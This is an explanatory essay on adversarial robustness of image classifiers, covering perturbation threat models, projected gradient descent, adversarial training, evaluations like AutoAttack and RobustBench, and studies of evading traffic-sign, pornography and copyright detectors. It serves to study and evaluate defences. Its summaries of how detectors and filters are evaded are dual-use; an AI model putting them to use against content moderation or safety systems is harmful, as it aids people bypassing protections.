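# What Robustness to Small Perturbations Says About Real Adversaries

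## What a perturbation threat model says

Adversarial robustness research studies inputs designed to make a machine-learning system fail. The system is usually a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to assign an input, such as a photograph or an email, one label from a list ("horse" or "ship", "spam" or "not spam"). Anyone who gains from a wrong label has a reason to tamper with the input, and the result is called an adversarial example. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the term for any input that an attacker has built to cause a mistake. Much of the literature uses it only for an input that the classifier handled correctly until the attacker altered it slightly. Most published robustness figures are based on this narrower definition, which implies a very particular kind of attacker.

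### Goal, knowledge, action space, order of moves

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and whether the attacker or the defender moves first. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, treats the threat model as part of the defence, because a claim without one is either impossible or trivial to refute. For example, a defender who claims only that a classifier "resists attack" can dismiss any successful attack as a kind the claim didn't cover.

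The attacker usually wants the classifier to output a wrong label, either any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a specific one (a targeted attack).

The attacker's knowledge can range from white-box access, where they can read the model's internals, including its learned parameters, to black-box access, where they can only send inputs and see outputs. In *Wild Patterns*, their history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) point out that even a black-box attacker knows what task the classifier performs, and therefore roughly what data it was trained on. The attacker can then train a substitute on similar data, attack the substitute, and try the result on the real target.

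Researchers mostly grant white-box access anyway, because they want the worst case. Biggio and Roli describe how a weaker attack can make a classifier look robust. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov tested a detector for malicious PDF files and found that their most aggressive evasion strategy worked on only 0.025% of the malicious files when the classifier was nonlinear. They credited the nonlinearity, but the low rate reflected the limits of their attack. Biggio and his co-authors then wrote an attack that follows the gradient of a nonlinear classifier, and Šrndić and Laskov later used it to evade detectors of the kind they had thought robust.

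The action space is everything the attacker is able to submit or do, whether or not it resembles an existing input. Here the perturbation threat model makes its strongest assumption: the attacker receives an input that they did not choose, and everything they can submit lies within a fixed small distance of it. (Real attackers seldom work under such a rule, which is the main complaint of Gilmer and colleagues.)

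The defender moves first by finishing the model, and the attacker then studies that fixed model. This order is harder for the defender than the reverse, because if the attacker had to commit first, the defender could collect samples of the attack and train on them.

### Measuring how far an input has moved

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers, so the difference between two pictures is also a list of numbers, usually written δ. A norm turns that list into a single size. Take a grey picture of three pixels with brightness 100, 150 and 200, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and suppose the attacker changes it to 103, 146 and 200. Then δ = (3, −4, 0), and the three common norms give three answers:

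- L∞ is the largest single change, ignoring its sign: 4.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5.
- L0 is the number of values that changed at all: 2.

If the attacker had instead raised the third pixel from 200 to 255 and left the others alone, L∞ and L2 would both be 55 and L0 would be 1. Which change is smaller therefore depends on the norm. An attacker under an L∞ limit can change every pixel slightly, which produces a faint blur, while one under an L0 limit can change a few pixels completely, which leaves visible specks.

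Under a perturbation bound, an attacker may change a given input by at most ε, measured in the chosen norm. The allowed inputs form the Lp ball around the original. The L∞ ball is a cube, because each value can change by up to ε independently of the others. Researchers often rescale brightness to run from 0 to 1, so a limit of eight brightness levels becomes ε = 8/255, or about 0.03. This is the standard L∞ bound for CIFAR10, a collection of small colour pictures in ten classes that is used in much of this work.

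### From spam to ostriches

The earliest work, *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi et al., 2004), modelled spam filtering as a game in which filter and spammer each have costs and gains. It did not deal with imperceptible changes. In the simplest version, the spammer can add words to a message at a cost of one unit each and earns 20 units when the message gets through, so adding more than 20 words is unprofitable. Of the 481 spam messages in the test collection, an ordinary filter missed 94 before the attack and all 481 after it; a filter that anticipated the spammer's best strategy missed 93.

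That recovery is impressive, but it depended a good deal on the rules. The spammer had optimised against the old filter, while the new filter knew the spammer's costs fully and moved last. When Dalvi and colleagues let the two sides keep taking turns, the filter's results kept swinging between two values. The limit of 20 words is in effect an L0 bound, and it came from the spammer's costs and gains. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the spammer knows the filter perfectly and wrote the attacker's cost as a weighted sum of the changes to each feature, which is already a distance from a starting message.

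Work on images began from a different curiosity. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted to know what such networks (layered classifiers with very many learned parameters) had learned. They took it for granted that a tiny change to a picture does not change what it shows, and expected a good network to keep its label too. To check, they searched for the smallest change $r$ that would make a classifier $f$ give the picture $x$ a chosen wrong label $l$:

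$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r)=l,\;\; x+r\in[0,1]^m .$$

The last condition keeps all $m$ pixel values within the legal range. For every network and every sample tried, the search found an altered picture that people could hardly tell from the original and that the network got wrong. In one set of examples, the image classifier AlexNet labelled every altered picture an ostrich. Random noise did far less harm. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a network still got 51% right with so much noise added that people could hardly read the digits, while the search's much fainter changes reduced its accuracy to zero. Many of the altered pictures also fooled networks with different designs or different training data, which is why attacking a substitute can work.

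In all of this, the size of the change was a finding, and there was no ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, fixed the allowed size in advance. They argued that an ordinary digital picture discards everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a sensible classifier should give the same answer to two inputs that differ by less than that in every value.

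They also explained why such small changes matter. In a linear classifier with $n$ inputs and weights of average magnitude $m$, an attacker who moves each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\epsilon m n$. This shift grows with $n$, while the L∞ size of the change stays at ε. For a 32×32 colour image and ε = 8/255, the shift is about $96m$, as much as changing 96 inputs with weights of size $m$ from 0 to 1.

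The argument led to the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes little computation and makes one such move using the gradient of the network's error. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, one type of network got 89.4% of the attacked digits wrong. After Goodfellow and colleagues mixed attacked digits into its training, its error rate on them fell to 17.9%. A quarter of the brightness range is much coarser than a sensor's precision. They justified it on the grounds that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank, so people can still read the digits. The bound was already being justified by what a person can make out, and no longer by what a camera records.

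### Adversarial training and projected gradient descent

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula, which became the standard one:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right].$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. The loss $L$ is large when a network with parameters $\theta$ does badly on an input whose true label is $y$. In the inner maximum, the attacker finds the allowed change to the input that makes the loss largest. In the outer minimum, the defender chooses parameters that keep this worst loss small, on average over data drawn from the distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Adversarial training follows the formula fairly literally. The defender attacks the current network on a batch of training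 pictures, adjusts the parameters so that the network does better on the attacked versions, and repeats with the next batch.

Solving the inner problem exactly is out of reach for a large network, so in practice a search called projected gradient descent (PGD) takes its place:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\left(x^{t}+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\right).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each value in the picture, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. The sign keeps only that direction, so every value moves by the same step α. The projection Π then pulls back any value that is more than ε from its original. With ε = 8 and α = 2, a pixel that begins at 100 might go to 102, 104, 106 and 108; a fifth step to 110 would be pulled back to 108. The search usually starts from a random point in the ball, and a careful tester runs it several times.

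Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after the strongest attack tried within the perturbation bound, so the figure depends on which attacks were tried. The CIFAR10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly. With ε = 8, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under a one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under twenty steps. Only the last figure counts as robust accuracy, and even that is an upper bound, because a better search could lower it. The attacker's access to the network also mattered. When the attacks came from an independently trained copy of the network, a black-box setting, the lowest accuracy was 64.2%.

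Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. They based this on running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and finding that all the runs ended at similar losses. They granted that there might be rare points with much higher loss that gradient-based attacks would not find. Ruling those out requires a proof. A certified radius is a distance around one input within which the classifier's answer is proven not to change. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep-learning theory, that an attack may fail because the model is robust or merely because the search was poor, whereas a certificate covers every point in the stated set.

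### Why researchers liked the bound

Perturbation limits are appealing partly because anyone can check by subtraction whether an attack stayed within them, and because two groups that use the same data, norm and ε can compare their results. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) lists this comparability as one purpose of the limits, along with the practical purposes of keeping inputs valid and attacks undetected.

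The bound also makes relabelling unnecessary. If the altered picture looks the same as the original, the original label is still correct, so a computer can score millions of attacks without anyone looking at them. Mądry and colleagues chose their allowed set as a stand-in for "looks the same" and left better measures of similarity to later research.

Limiting a perturbation's size to ε can stand in for keeping a picture's label unchanged only while ε is small. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an attacker who may move every value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into the same grey rectangle, and no classifier could then recover the label. The label can also change at a much smaller ε. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people CIFAR10 pictures that had fooled their best network within the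 standard limit of 8/255. From this small study, they estimated that roughly a tenth of attacked pictures no longer fit their original label. Some of the errors that a benchmark counts against the network are therefore ones a person would make too.

Biggio and Roli prefer to plot accuracy against ε, the largest perturbation the attacker is allowed, rather than report it at a single value. In their example, a humanoid robot's vision system had to recognise 28 kinds of object. A defence that rejected inputs unlike the training data helped against small perturbations but stopped helping as they grew. Testing only at a small ε would have made the defence look better than it was.

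### The size of the ball

A CIFAR10 picture has 32×32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. Each value can take 256 levels, so there are 256³⁰⁷², or about 10⁷³⁹⁸, possible pictures. At ε = 8/255, each value can move up or down by as many as eight levels, giving 17 possible levels including the original (fewer near the ends of the scale). The ball around one picture therefore holds about 17³⁰⁷², or 10³⁷⁸⁰, pictures.

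No tester can try that many pictures. A twenty-step run of PGD tests twenty of them, and 100,000 restarts bring the count to two million. The gradient makes these far better choices than random draws, but without a certificate, a robust accuracy figure still comes from a search that can't cover the whole space.

If an attacker can upload any picture, the same ball contains about one in 10³⁶¹⁸ of the pictures they can submit. Balls around a million different pictures would raise the number covered only from about 10³⁷⁸⁰ to 10³⁷⁸⁶. Almost all of the 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible pictures are coloured static, so the ratio doesn't measure risk. But most meaningful pictures are also outside the ball, including practically every other photograph of a horse and this same photograph with its brightness turned up by nine levels.

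## Describing what the real attacker can change

The pictures outside the ball matter only if the attacker could submit one and still get what they want. Gilmer and colleagues built a classification of action spaces around this condition, based on where the attacker's input comes from and what must still be true of it when the attacker submits it. Their five classes range from the tightest rules to none.

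| Class | Starting point | What the submitted input must satisfy | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Given to the attacker | Nobody can tell it from the original | None |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Given to the attacker | It still has the same content, however visible the change | Pirated stream of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Attacker's choice | It looks or sounds to people like a real input | Hidden command to a voice assistant |
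| Content-constrained input | Attacker's choice | It carries a payload, the thing the attack has to deliver | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Attacker's choice | Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone |

An attacker's place in the table depends on their goal and what would spoil it. For example, a pirate might resell a pay-per-view boxing match as an illegal stream while a program searches for copies of the broadcast. The pirate can't choose the starting point, because customers want tonight's match. Little would spoil the attack except a takedown or a picture too poor to follow. Customers put up with odd cropping or a camera pointed at a television, and pirates already use both. The action space is therefore every video in which viewers can still follow the fight. An Lp ball around the original covers almost none of that space. Even moving the whole picture sideways by one pixel, which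 hardly anyone would notice, is usually a large change in every Lp norm.

The pirate's viewers are on the attacker's side, but not every attacker has a willing audience. Gilmer and colleagues put the pirate in the same class as a person who posts compromising pictures of someone else to a social network that filters them automatically. The victim must be recognisable, but the people who see the picture are bystanders with no wish to help the attacker.

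An attacker can target a voice assistant by hiding an instruction, such as an order to unlock a door, in a voicemail or a television advertisement. The attacker can use any recording that doesn't make the people nearby suspicious. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that this scenario only arises if someone is listening and the assistant doesn't read the command back aloud. If the room is empty, the attacker can play any noise and belongs in the bottom row. Gilmer and colleagues also ask whether a nearly unchanged recording would arouse less suspicion than a short burst of meaningless noise, and the answer probably depends on the setting.

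Spammers and malware authors need only their payload, an advertisement that people can read or a program that runs. They can build the rest from scratch. Some spammers put their text into a picture and design all of it to defeat the filter, so there is no original to measure a distance from. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition has even more freedom, because nobody is watching and anything that opens the phone will work. The thief still has to make a mask or print a picture, but Gilmer and colleagues treat such physical limits as a separate matter that can arise in any class of attack.

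### The missing scenario and the stop sign

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attacker would have to make indistinguishable changes, and found no compelling example. They grant that subtlety often helps, since a faint change may be easier to deny or may work for longer before anyone notices. But if the faint change fails, the attacker can make a visible one or start from a different input, and a threat model that bounds the perturbation excludes both options.

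Researchers' most common example was a stop sign altered slightly so that self-driving cars misread it. The best-known signs of this kind carry quite visible stickers, but Gilmer and colleagues' more basic objection is that someone who wants cars to crash at a junction can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. This takes no knowledge of machine learning, and it works in any light and from any angle. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a carmaker has to deal with missing signs whether or not anyone attacks them.

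The sticker attacks have proved less reliable than first reported. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested them on four commercial car models from leading brands in the United States. Because manufacturers keep their recognition software secret, the researchers designed the stickers on public recognition models. They tested 30 combinations of attack, public model, sign and car, using stop signs and 25 mph signs. The stickers worked every time in two combinations and had no effect in the other 28, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average of 51.6%.

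Wang and colleagues trace part of the gap to memory. Once one of these cars detects a sign, it keeps the result until it has passed the sign. A sticker meant to hide the sign must therefore work at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are 20 such moments and the sticker has an independent 90% chance of working at each, it hides the sign on only 12% of approaches (0.9²⁰). Memory also helps an attacker who uses a fake sign, because the car only has to detect it once. With an independent 10% chance of detection at each of the 20 moments, the fake sign succeeds on 88% of approaches. Successive video frames resemble each other, so real figures would be less extreme. Still, when Wang and colleagues rescored earlier attacks with memory included, some with success rates of roughly 50% to 90% dropped to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

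For an attacker, all this favours knocking the sign over, which leaves the camera no sign to detect or store. But it should not reassure the owner of a car on which the stickers worked every time, because the stickers' low average success rate comes from the other cars. Wang and colleagues do not say which models they tested.

### Where small changes help

In the talk slides *Adversarial attacks that matter*, Carlini scored attack research on new ideas, a real system and a realistic threat model. He named content filters, malware detectors and ad blockers as targets worth attacking, but noted that Lp perturbations "don't matter" for malware. An attacker is more likely to want a small change when the target is a content filter or an ad blocker.

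In image moderation, the most obvious place to expect small perturbations, the evidence suggests that attackers make easily visible changes instead. *Stealthy Porn* (Yuan, Tang and colleagues, 2019) studied what advertisers of illicit services actually post. From about 4.04 million images on two Chinese platforms, Baidu Tieba and Sina Weibo, the researchers' software picked out 4,353 pornographic adverts that at least one of four widely used detectors had missed. Of these, 35.6% got past all four. Noise had been added to 49% of the images, 35% have something covering part of the body, 25% are at an angle and 19% are blurred. The researchers also looked for images with almost invisible changes that beat all four detectors, and found none.

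Their software might have been unable to detect such images, so they tested it on 200 made with a standard gradient-based attack on one of the detectors. It caught 196. The check is useful but not conclusive, since the attack was not aimed at their own software, and the survey covers only two platforms. Even so, the survey's finding fits the table. The advertiser needs an enticing picture and a readable contact address, and loses little if viewers notice the tampering. In the largest campaign, 1,238 of the 1,325 images were variants of the same picture, altered with noise, blur, colour changes and similar effects. The effect of a crude change can also depend on its exact form. When Yuan and colleagues rotated ordinary pornographic images by 45 degrees, two of the detectors missed many more of them, while a rotation of 90 degrees made little difference.

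Limiting the attacker to small changes is more realistic in copyright matching. In *Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems*, Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein (2019) altered 30-second fragments of two well-known songs. Because the commercial systems are secret, they instead attacked a small neural network that imitates a published method of recognising music, under an L∞ limit. On a scale from 0 to 1, a change of 0.03 got past AudioTag, a free music-recognition service, and a listener would not easily notice it. Fooling YouTube's Content ID took a change of up to 0.10, which was quite noticeable, although anyone could still recognise the song.

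Random noise also got past both systems, but it had to be about four times as large for AudioTag and three times as large for YouTube. An uploader who wants a clean recording therefore has good reason to compute the change carefully. But the uploader doesn't have to keep the change under a fixed limit. When small changes failed on YouTube, the researchers raised the limit, ε, as a pirate would. Content ID's operator could have correctly established that it resisted changes of up to 0.03 and still known very little about whether the songs would get through.

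Ad blocking comes closest to the standard rules. *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018) studies blockers that recognise adverts by their appearance. Publishers had been evading older blockers by scrambling the page's code, which readers never see. That doesn't work against a blocker that uses the page as displayed, so an advertising network has to change what is on the screen. The network can download the blocker and study it, which amounts to white-box access. It has to show particular adverts, so it can't keep drawing new ones until one gets past the blocker, and it doesn't want to spoil the page for visitors.

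For these reasons, Tramèr and colleagues call the small-perturbation threat model "entirely appropriate" here, in a direct reply to Gilmer and colleagues. Their attacks succeeded against all seven visual detectors they targeted, and a single perturbation worked on nearly every combination of website and advert.

They are right about the starting point, but the limit on size is less strict than they suggest in their reply. Visitors have never seen the original advert, so the altered one only has to look like a normal advert to them, though the advertiser does have the original and might object to a bad copy. In another of their attacks on the same blocker, the attacker has much more freedom. A Facebook user posts an image that makes the blocker hide someone else's post, and can start from any picture. A defender therefore needs to write down an action space for each attacker and goal, even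 when protecting only one model.

### The bound as a test bed

Researchers can defend the bound while conceding that most attackers ignore it. According to Gilmer and colleagues, who include Goodfellow, the 2014 paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy offered Lp-bounded examples as a toy problem that was easy to score, in the hope that a solution would carry over to harder problems. In a footnote, Goodfellow adds that work on small perturbations can be useful basic research even if it has no immediate bearing on security.

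If an attacker can submit everything in the ball and more, they can use any error inside it, provided that the small change leaves the payload intact. Low robust accuracy therefore indicates vulnerability under all the looser rules as well. High robust accuracy does not guarantee robustness under those rules, as Gilmer and colleagues showed with the handwritten digits of MNIST. They took the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand L∞ changes of up to 0.3, which nobody had yet broken under that rule, and tested it under the content-preserving rule. Their attack changed the background freely but left the digit and a two-pixel margin around it untouched. People could still read every digit, but the network's accuracy fell to zero.

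A larger ε would not have helped, because a ball big enough to contain these pictures would also contain pictures of other digits. A cruder attack drew a line across the picture at a random angle. It used no knowledge of the network and typically needed only six tries to produce an error. These results come from one network on one very simple data set, so they can't show how often robustness fails to carry over. But they are enough to show that a high score inside the ball isn't evidence about the content-preserving attacker, who still has less freedom than a spammer.

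### Choosing the starting point

An attacker can gain a great deal without making any larger change, simply by choosing which input to start from. Robust accuracy is an average over test inputs that the attacker did not pick. Suppose it is 70%, so the attack works on 30% of inputs. An attacker who has to use one particular input, like the pirate with tonight's match, has a 30% chance that the attack will work on it. One who can try ten inputs has a much better chance of finding at least one that is vulnerable:

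$$1-0.7^{10}\approx 0.97.$$

The calculation assumes that the ten inputs are independent draws from the same distribution as the test set. On that assumption, even high robust accuracy gives way after a moderate number of tries:

| Robust accuracy | Chance of a vulnerable input among ten | Inputs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 70% | 97% | 9 |
| 90% | 65% | 29 |
| 99% | 10% | 299 |

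Independence can fail in favour of either the defender or the attacker. Ten photographs of the same horse, taken a second apart, may all be vulnerable or all be safe. In the extreme case, the chance of finding a vulnerable one stays at 30% however many the attacker takes. But attackers need not choose photographs at random. If they know that the classifier does badly on horses seen from behind, they will start with those.

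Where the attacker makes the tries also matters. With white-box access, an attacker can test a thousand inputs on their own computer and submit only one that works, so the defender sees a single, successful attempt. Without such access, the attacker may have to make each try on the real system. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a social network might ban someone the first time they upload a forbidden picture. That person would have only the 30% chance from a single try, unless they opened a new account. The table is therefore most alarming for systems that people can copy or query freely.

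An attacker who can choose the input may not have to alter it. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the system makes a mistake. They give the example of Not Hotdog, a phone app that judges whether a picture contains a hot dog, which users easily fooled with everyday objects, including a granola bar and a traffic cone. The CIFAR10 network of Mądry and colleagues classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, so the probability that it would misclassify at least one of ten independent pictures is 1 − 0.873¹⁰, or 74%. For a network that classifies 95% correctly, the probability is 40%. Many defences against small perturbations lower accuracy on unaltered inputs, and Gilmer and colleagues conclude that these defences make a system easier to attack for anyone who can choose the input.

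Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on this point and set out his own view in the same paper. The number of errors matters less to him than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them on other models. The fast gradient sign method, for instance, picks out a vanishingly small part of the input space, yet an undefended model nearly always fails there. Goodfellow would choose between models by estimating how often attackers will turn up. If a share $p$ of inputs comes from attackers, the expected accuracy is

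$$(1-p)\times\text{ordinary accuracy}+p\times\text{robust accuracy}.$$

In a comparison by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, one defended model became the better choice once attacks made up 7.1% of inputs. A second defended model, trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues, was not the best choice at any value of $p$.

This is a sensible way to choose a model when each error does a similar amount of harm, as with a filter that lets through some spam. It is less suitable when the attacker needs only one success, because $p$ can then be tiny and the average will look excellent even when the attack works.

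### A contest that allows any picture

When an attacker needs only one error and can start from any input, the natural test of a defence is whether anyone can find an error. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest based on this test. Defenders submit a model that labels a picture "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. Attackers receive the code and the trained model, and can submit any picture that a panel of people unanimously agrees clearly shows a bird or a bicycle. A single confident wrong answer breaks the defence. The first defence to survive 90 days wins half the prize money.

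The rules let a model abstain on every attack, so a model that never answered would win. To prevent this, Brown and colleagues require each model to answer correctly on at least 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures. A model can still abstain on a fifth of these pictures, which is more than a deployed filter usually could, because someone would have to review the uploads it abstained on or the site would have to refuse them.

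If attacks aren't limited to small changes to a labelled picture, the organisers also can't assume that the changed picture keeps its original label. That assumption made the standard benchmark easy to run. Without it, people have to look at every attack, so the proposal limits each team to ten attacks a day.

Brown and colleagues planned a warm-up for their contest with three fixed attacks, two that adjust pixels and one that shifts and rotates the picture. The contest's public repository, also called *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, reports scores that exclude the 20% of pictures on which each model is least confident. An image classifier with no special defence got 92.2% right under shifts and rotations, but only 1.6% and 4.0% under the two pixel attacks. In December 2019, Qin and Uesato submitted a model with a claimed score of 100% on all three. The repository lists that claim as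 awaiting verification and the full contest as still in preparation. Brown and colleagues had warned that defenders might fit their models to these particular attacks, so a perfect score here is a weaker result than withstanding attackers who can study the model and try new methods.

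## Checking the claim inside its own bound

Qin and Uesato's perfect score against three fixed attacks could mean that their model is robust or that the attacks were too weak. The same doubt applies to any robust accuracy measured under a perturbation bound. A defender should resolve it before using the figure to judge robustness against attackers who can exceed the bound, because a network that fails within the bound usually fails against those attackers too.

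### Why a measured score is an upper bound

For each test picture $x$ there is a smallest change, $\delta^*(x)$, that makes the classifier wrong. (If the classifier is wrong already, the size of this change is zero.) True robust accuracy at ε is the share of the $n$ test pictures for which the smallest change is larger than ε:

$$\rho^*(\epsilon)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\|\delta^*(x_i)\|>\epsilon\big].$$

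The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Nobody can compute $\delta^*$ exactly for a large network, so a tester runs an attack and records the size of the change it finds, $d(x)$. Because $d(x)$ can't be smaller than the smallest change that works, using it in place of $\delta^*$ gives a share at least as high as the true one. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) points out that more searching can lower a network's measured accuracy but never raise it.

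The documentation for *RobustBench*, a public benchmark by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, includes an example with 50 CIFAR10 pictures. The network classifies 46 correctly before any attack. A basic version of PGD leaves 29 correct, or 58%. A version that adjusts its own step size leaves 27, and a second run with a different loss causes one more error, leaving 26, or 52%.

The gap is similar on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists results for four adversarially trained networks on the same 1,000 pictures, with an L∞ limit of 4/255. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks.

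| Network | Unaltered pictures | 100 steps of PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

Even a hundred steps of PGD overstate the four networks' robust accuracy by 1.6 to 4.3 percentage points. These errors are small, and all four networks get their robustness from adversarial training. For many other kinds of defence, a better attack has removed nearly all of the claimed robustness.

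### How defences were overturned

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten methods of detecting adversarial examples, each of which adds a check that rejects suspicious inputs. The methods' designers had mostly tested them on attacks that didn't take the check into account. Carlini and Wagner instead used adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. They searched for changes to an input that would both fool the classifier and pass the check, and they defeated all ten methods.

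A year later, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted. Seven of them relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker. The paper's attacks broke six of these seven completely and the other partially, each within the threat model its designers had chosen. One of the remaining two defences was the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

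A defence can hide its gradient without becoming robust. Suppose that it rounds every brightness value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the classifier sees the picture. Pixels of 100, 101, 102 and 103 all become 96. Since a very small change to the pixel does not affect the output, the gradient is zero, so PGD leaves the picture unchanged and the tester records a success for the defence. But an attacker who raises the pixel from 100 to 105, well within a limit of eight levels, moves the rounded value from 96 to 112. The rounding has helped the attacker by turning a change of 5 levels into one of 16.

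To find such changes, Athalye and colleagues kept the rounding when they computed the network's answer, but treated it as if it did nothing when they computed the gradient. This gives an approximate direction that is usually good enough for the search. When a defence changed each input randomly, they averaged the gradient over many random draws so that the attack worked against the defence's typical behaviour.

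By 2020, most designers knew to try adaptive attacks on their own defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry circumvented all thirteen defences they studied from leading conferences, although the original papers had generally attempted such attacks. No single method worked on all thirteen, so the researchers had to work out what each defence depended on and write an attack aimed at that.

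These counts don't give a failure rate for defences in general, since researchers chose most of the targets. The seven in nine comes closest, because Athalye and colleagues covered the defences of one type at a single conference. The record still suggests giving little weight to the score published with a new defence until other people have tried to break it.

### Signs of a failed search

A reader can sometimes tell from the published numbers alone that an attack failed to search properly. A stronger attacker can always copy a weaker one, so giving the attacker more steps, knowledge or room should never improve the defender's score. Athalye and colleagues turned this into several warning signs:

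- A one-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- Random changes inside the ball cause errors on pictures where the gradient-based attack finds none.
- Accuracy stops falling as ε grows, or stays above zero when there is no limit at all.

A failed attack is easy to spot once ε passes half the brightness range, because an attacker can then turn every picture into the same grey rectangle. A classifier that gives the same answer for every picture is right only 10% of the time on ten equally common classes, so if a paper reports 40% accuracy at that size, the attack must have failed.

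The results of Mądry and colleagues pass the checks on steps and access, since twenty-step attacks did more harm than one-step attacks and black-box attacks did less harm than white-box ones. But passing these checks rules out only the larger failures. The PGD results in the ImageNet table would not look suspicious either, yet they are up to 4.3 points too high.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Adaptive attacks take expert time, although researchers have begun to hand some of the work to AI agents. Scores from adaptive attacks are also hard to compare, because two experts may attack the same defence differently. Croce and Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 as a fixed procedure that needs no tuning. It runs four attacks in turn and counts a picture as robust only if all four fail.

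Two of the four are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and differ in the loss they try to increase. The first uses the ordinary loss, whose gradient can vanish when a network is very confident. For example, if a network gives three classes the scores 10, 4 and 2, and its designer multiplies every score by 100, the ranking stays the same, but the computed probability of the top class rounds to 1 and the gradient rounds to zero. The second loss avoids this by using the lead of the correct class over the best wrong one, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. In this example, that ratio is (10 − 4)/(10 − 2) = 0.75 both before and after the multiplication.

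The third attack looks for the smallest change that reaches the boundary between two classes. The fourth, Square, changes randomly placed square patches and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients, so it can still make progress when a defence hides them. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and, in all but one case, measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported.

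RobustBench ranks models mainly by their AutoAttack results. Croce and colleagues started it because, with more than 3,000 papers on the subject, it was often unclear which defences worked. To enter, a model must have gradients that are generally not zero, always give the same output for the same input, and not run an optimisation of its own while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without becoming much more robust. An AutoAttack score on RobustBench is therefore better evidence of robustness than the same score for a defence that randomises its inputs. Croce and colleagues also accept results from adaptive attacks, to show the best known estimate of each model's robustness.

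Scionis and colleagues tested how much AutoAttack misses. They built their own sets of attacks, tuned them on 17 defended models and compared them with AutoAttack on 13 others. Under the L∞ norm, at the usual ε, their largest set did slightly worse than AutoAttack, leaving accuracy 0.2 points higher on average. Under the L2 norm it did better, leaving accuracy 1.5 points lower on average. One ImageNet model's accuracy under L2 attack was 20.3% with AutoAttack and 15.5% with their set.

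The L∞ comparison is reassuring for the best-known benchmark figures, but it doesn't show that they are nearly accurate. All the attacks Scionis and colleagues used follow gradients, and they acknowledge that their method can't fairly test a defence that hides gradients. They also found that a model's rank depended on the L∞ limit, ε. As they varied ε on ImageNet, each of the ten models moved at least two places.

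More searching can only lower a model's score, so a defender can sometimes reject a candidate without running the full test. Scionis and colleagues measured one defence with up to 12,000 passes through the network per picture and a rival with up to 4,000. The rival's accuracy was already lower at every ε, so further testing could not have put it ahead. If the rival had scored higher, the defender would have had to run the full test on it before choosing it.

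### The highest scores

On CIFAR10 at ε = 8/255, the best published networks correctly classify roughly three quarters of attacked images. The exact record depends on which evaluation one accepts.

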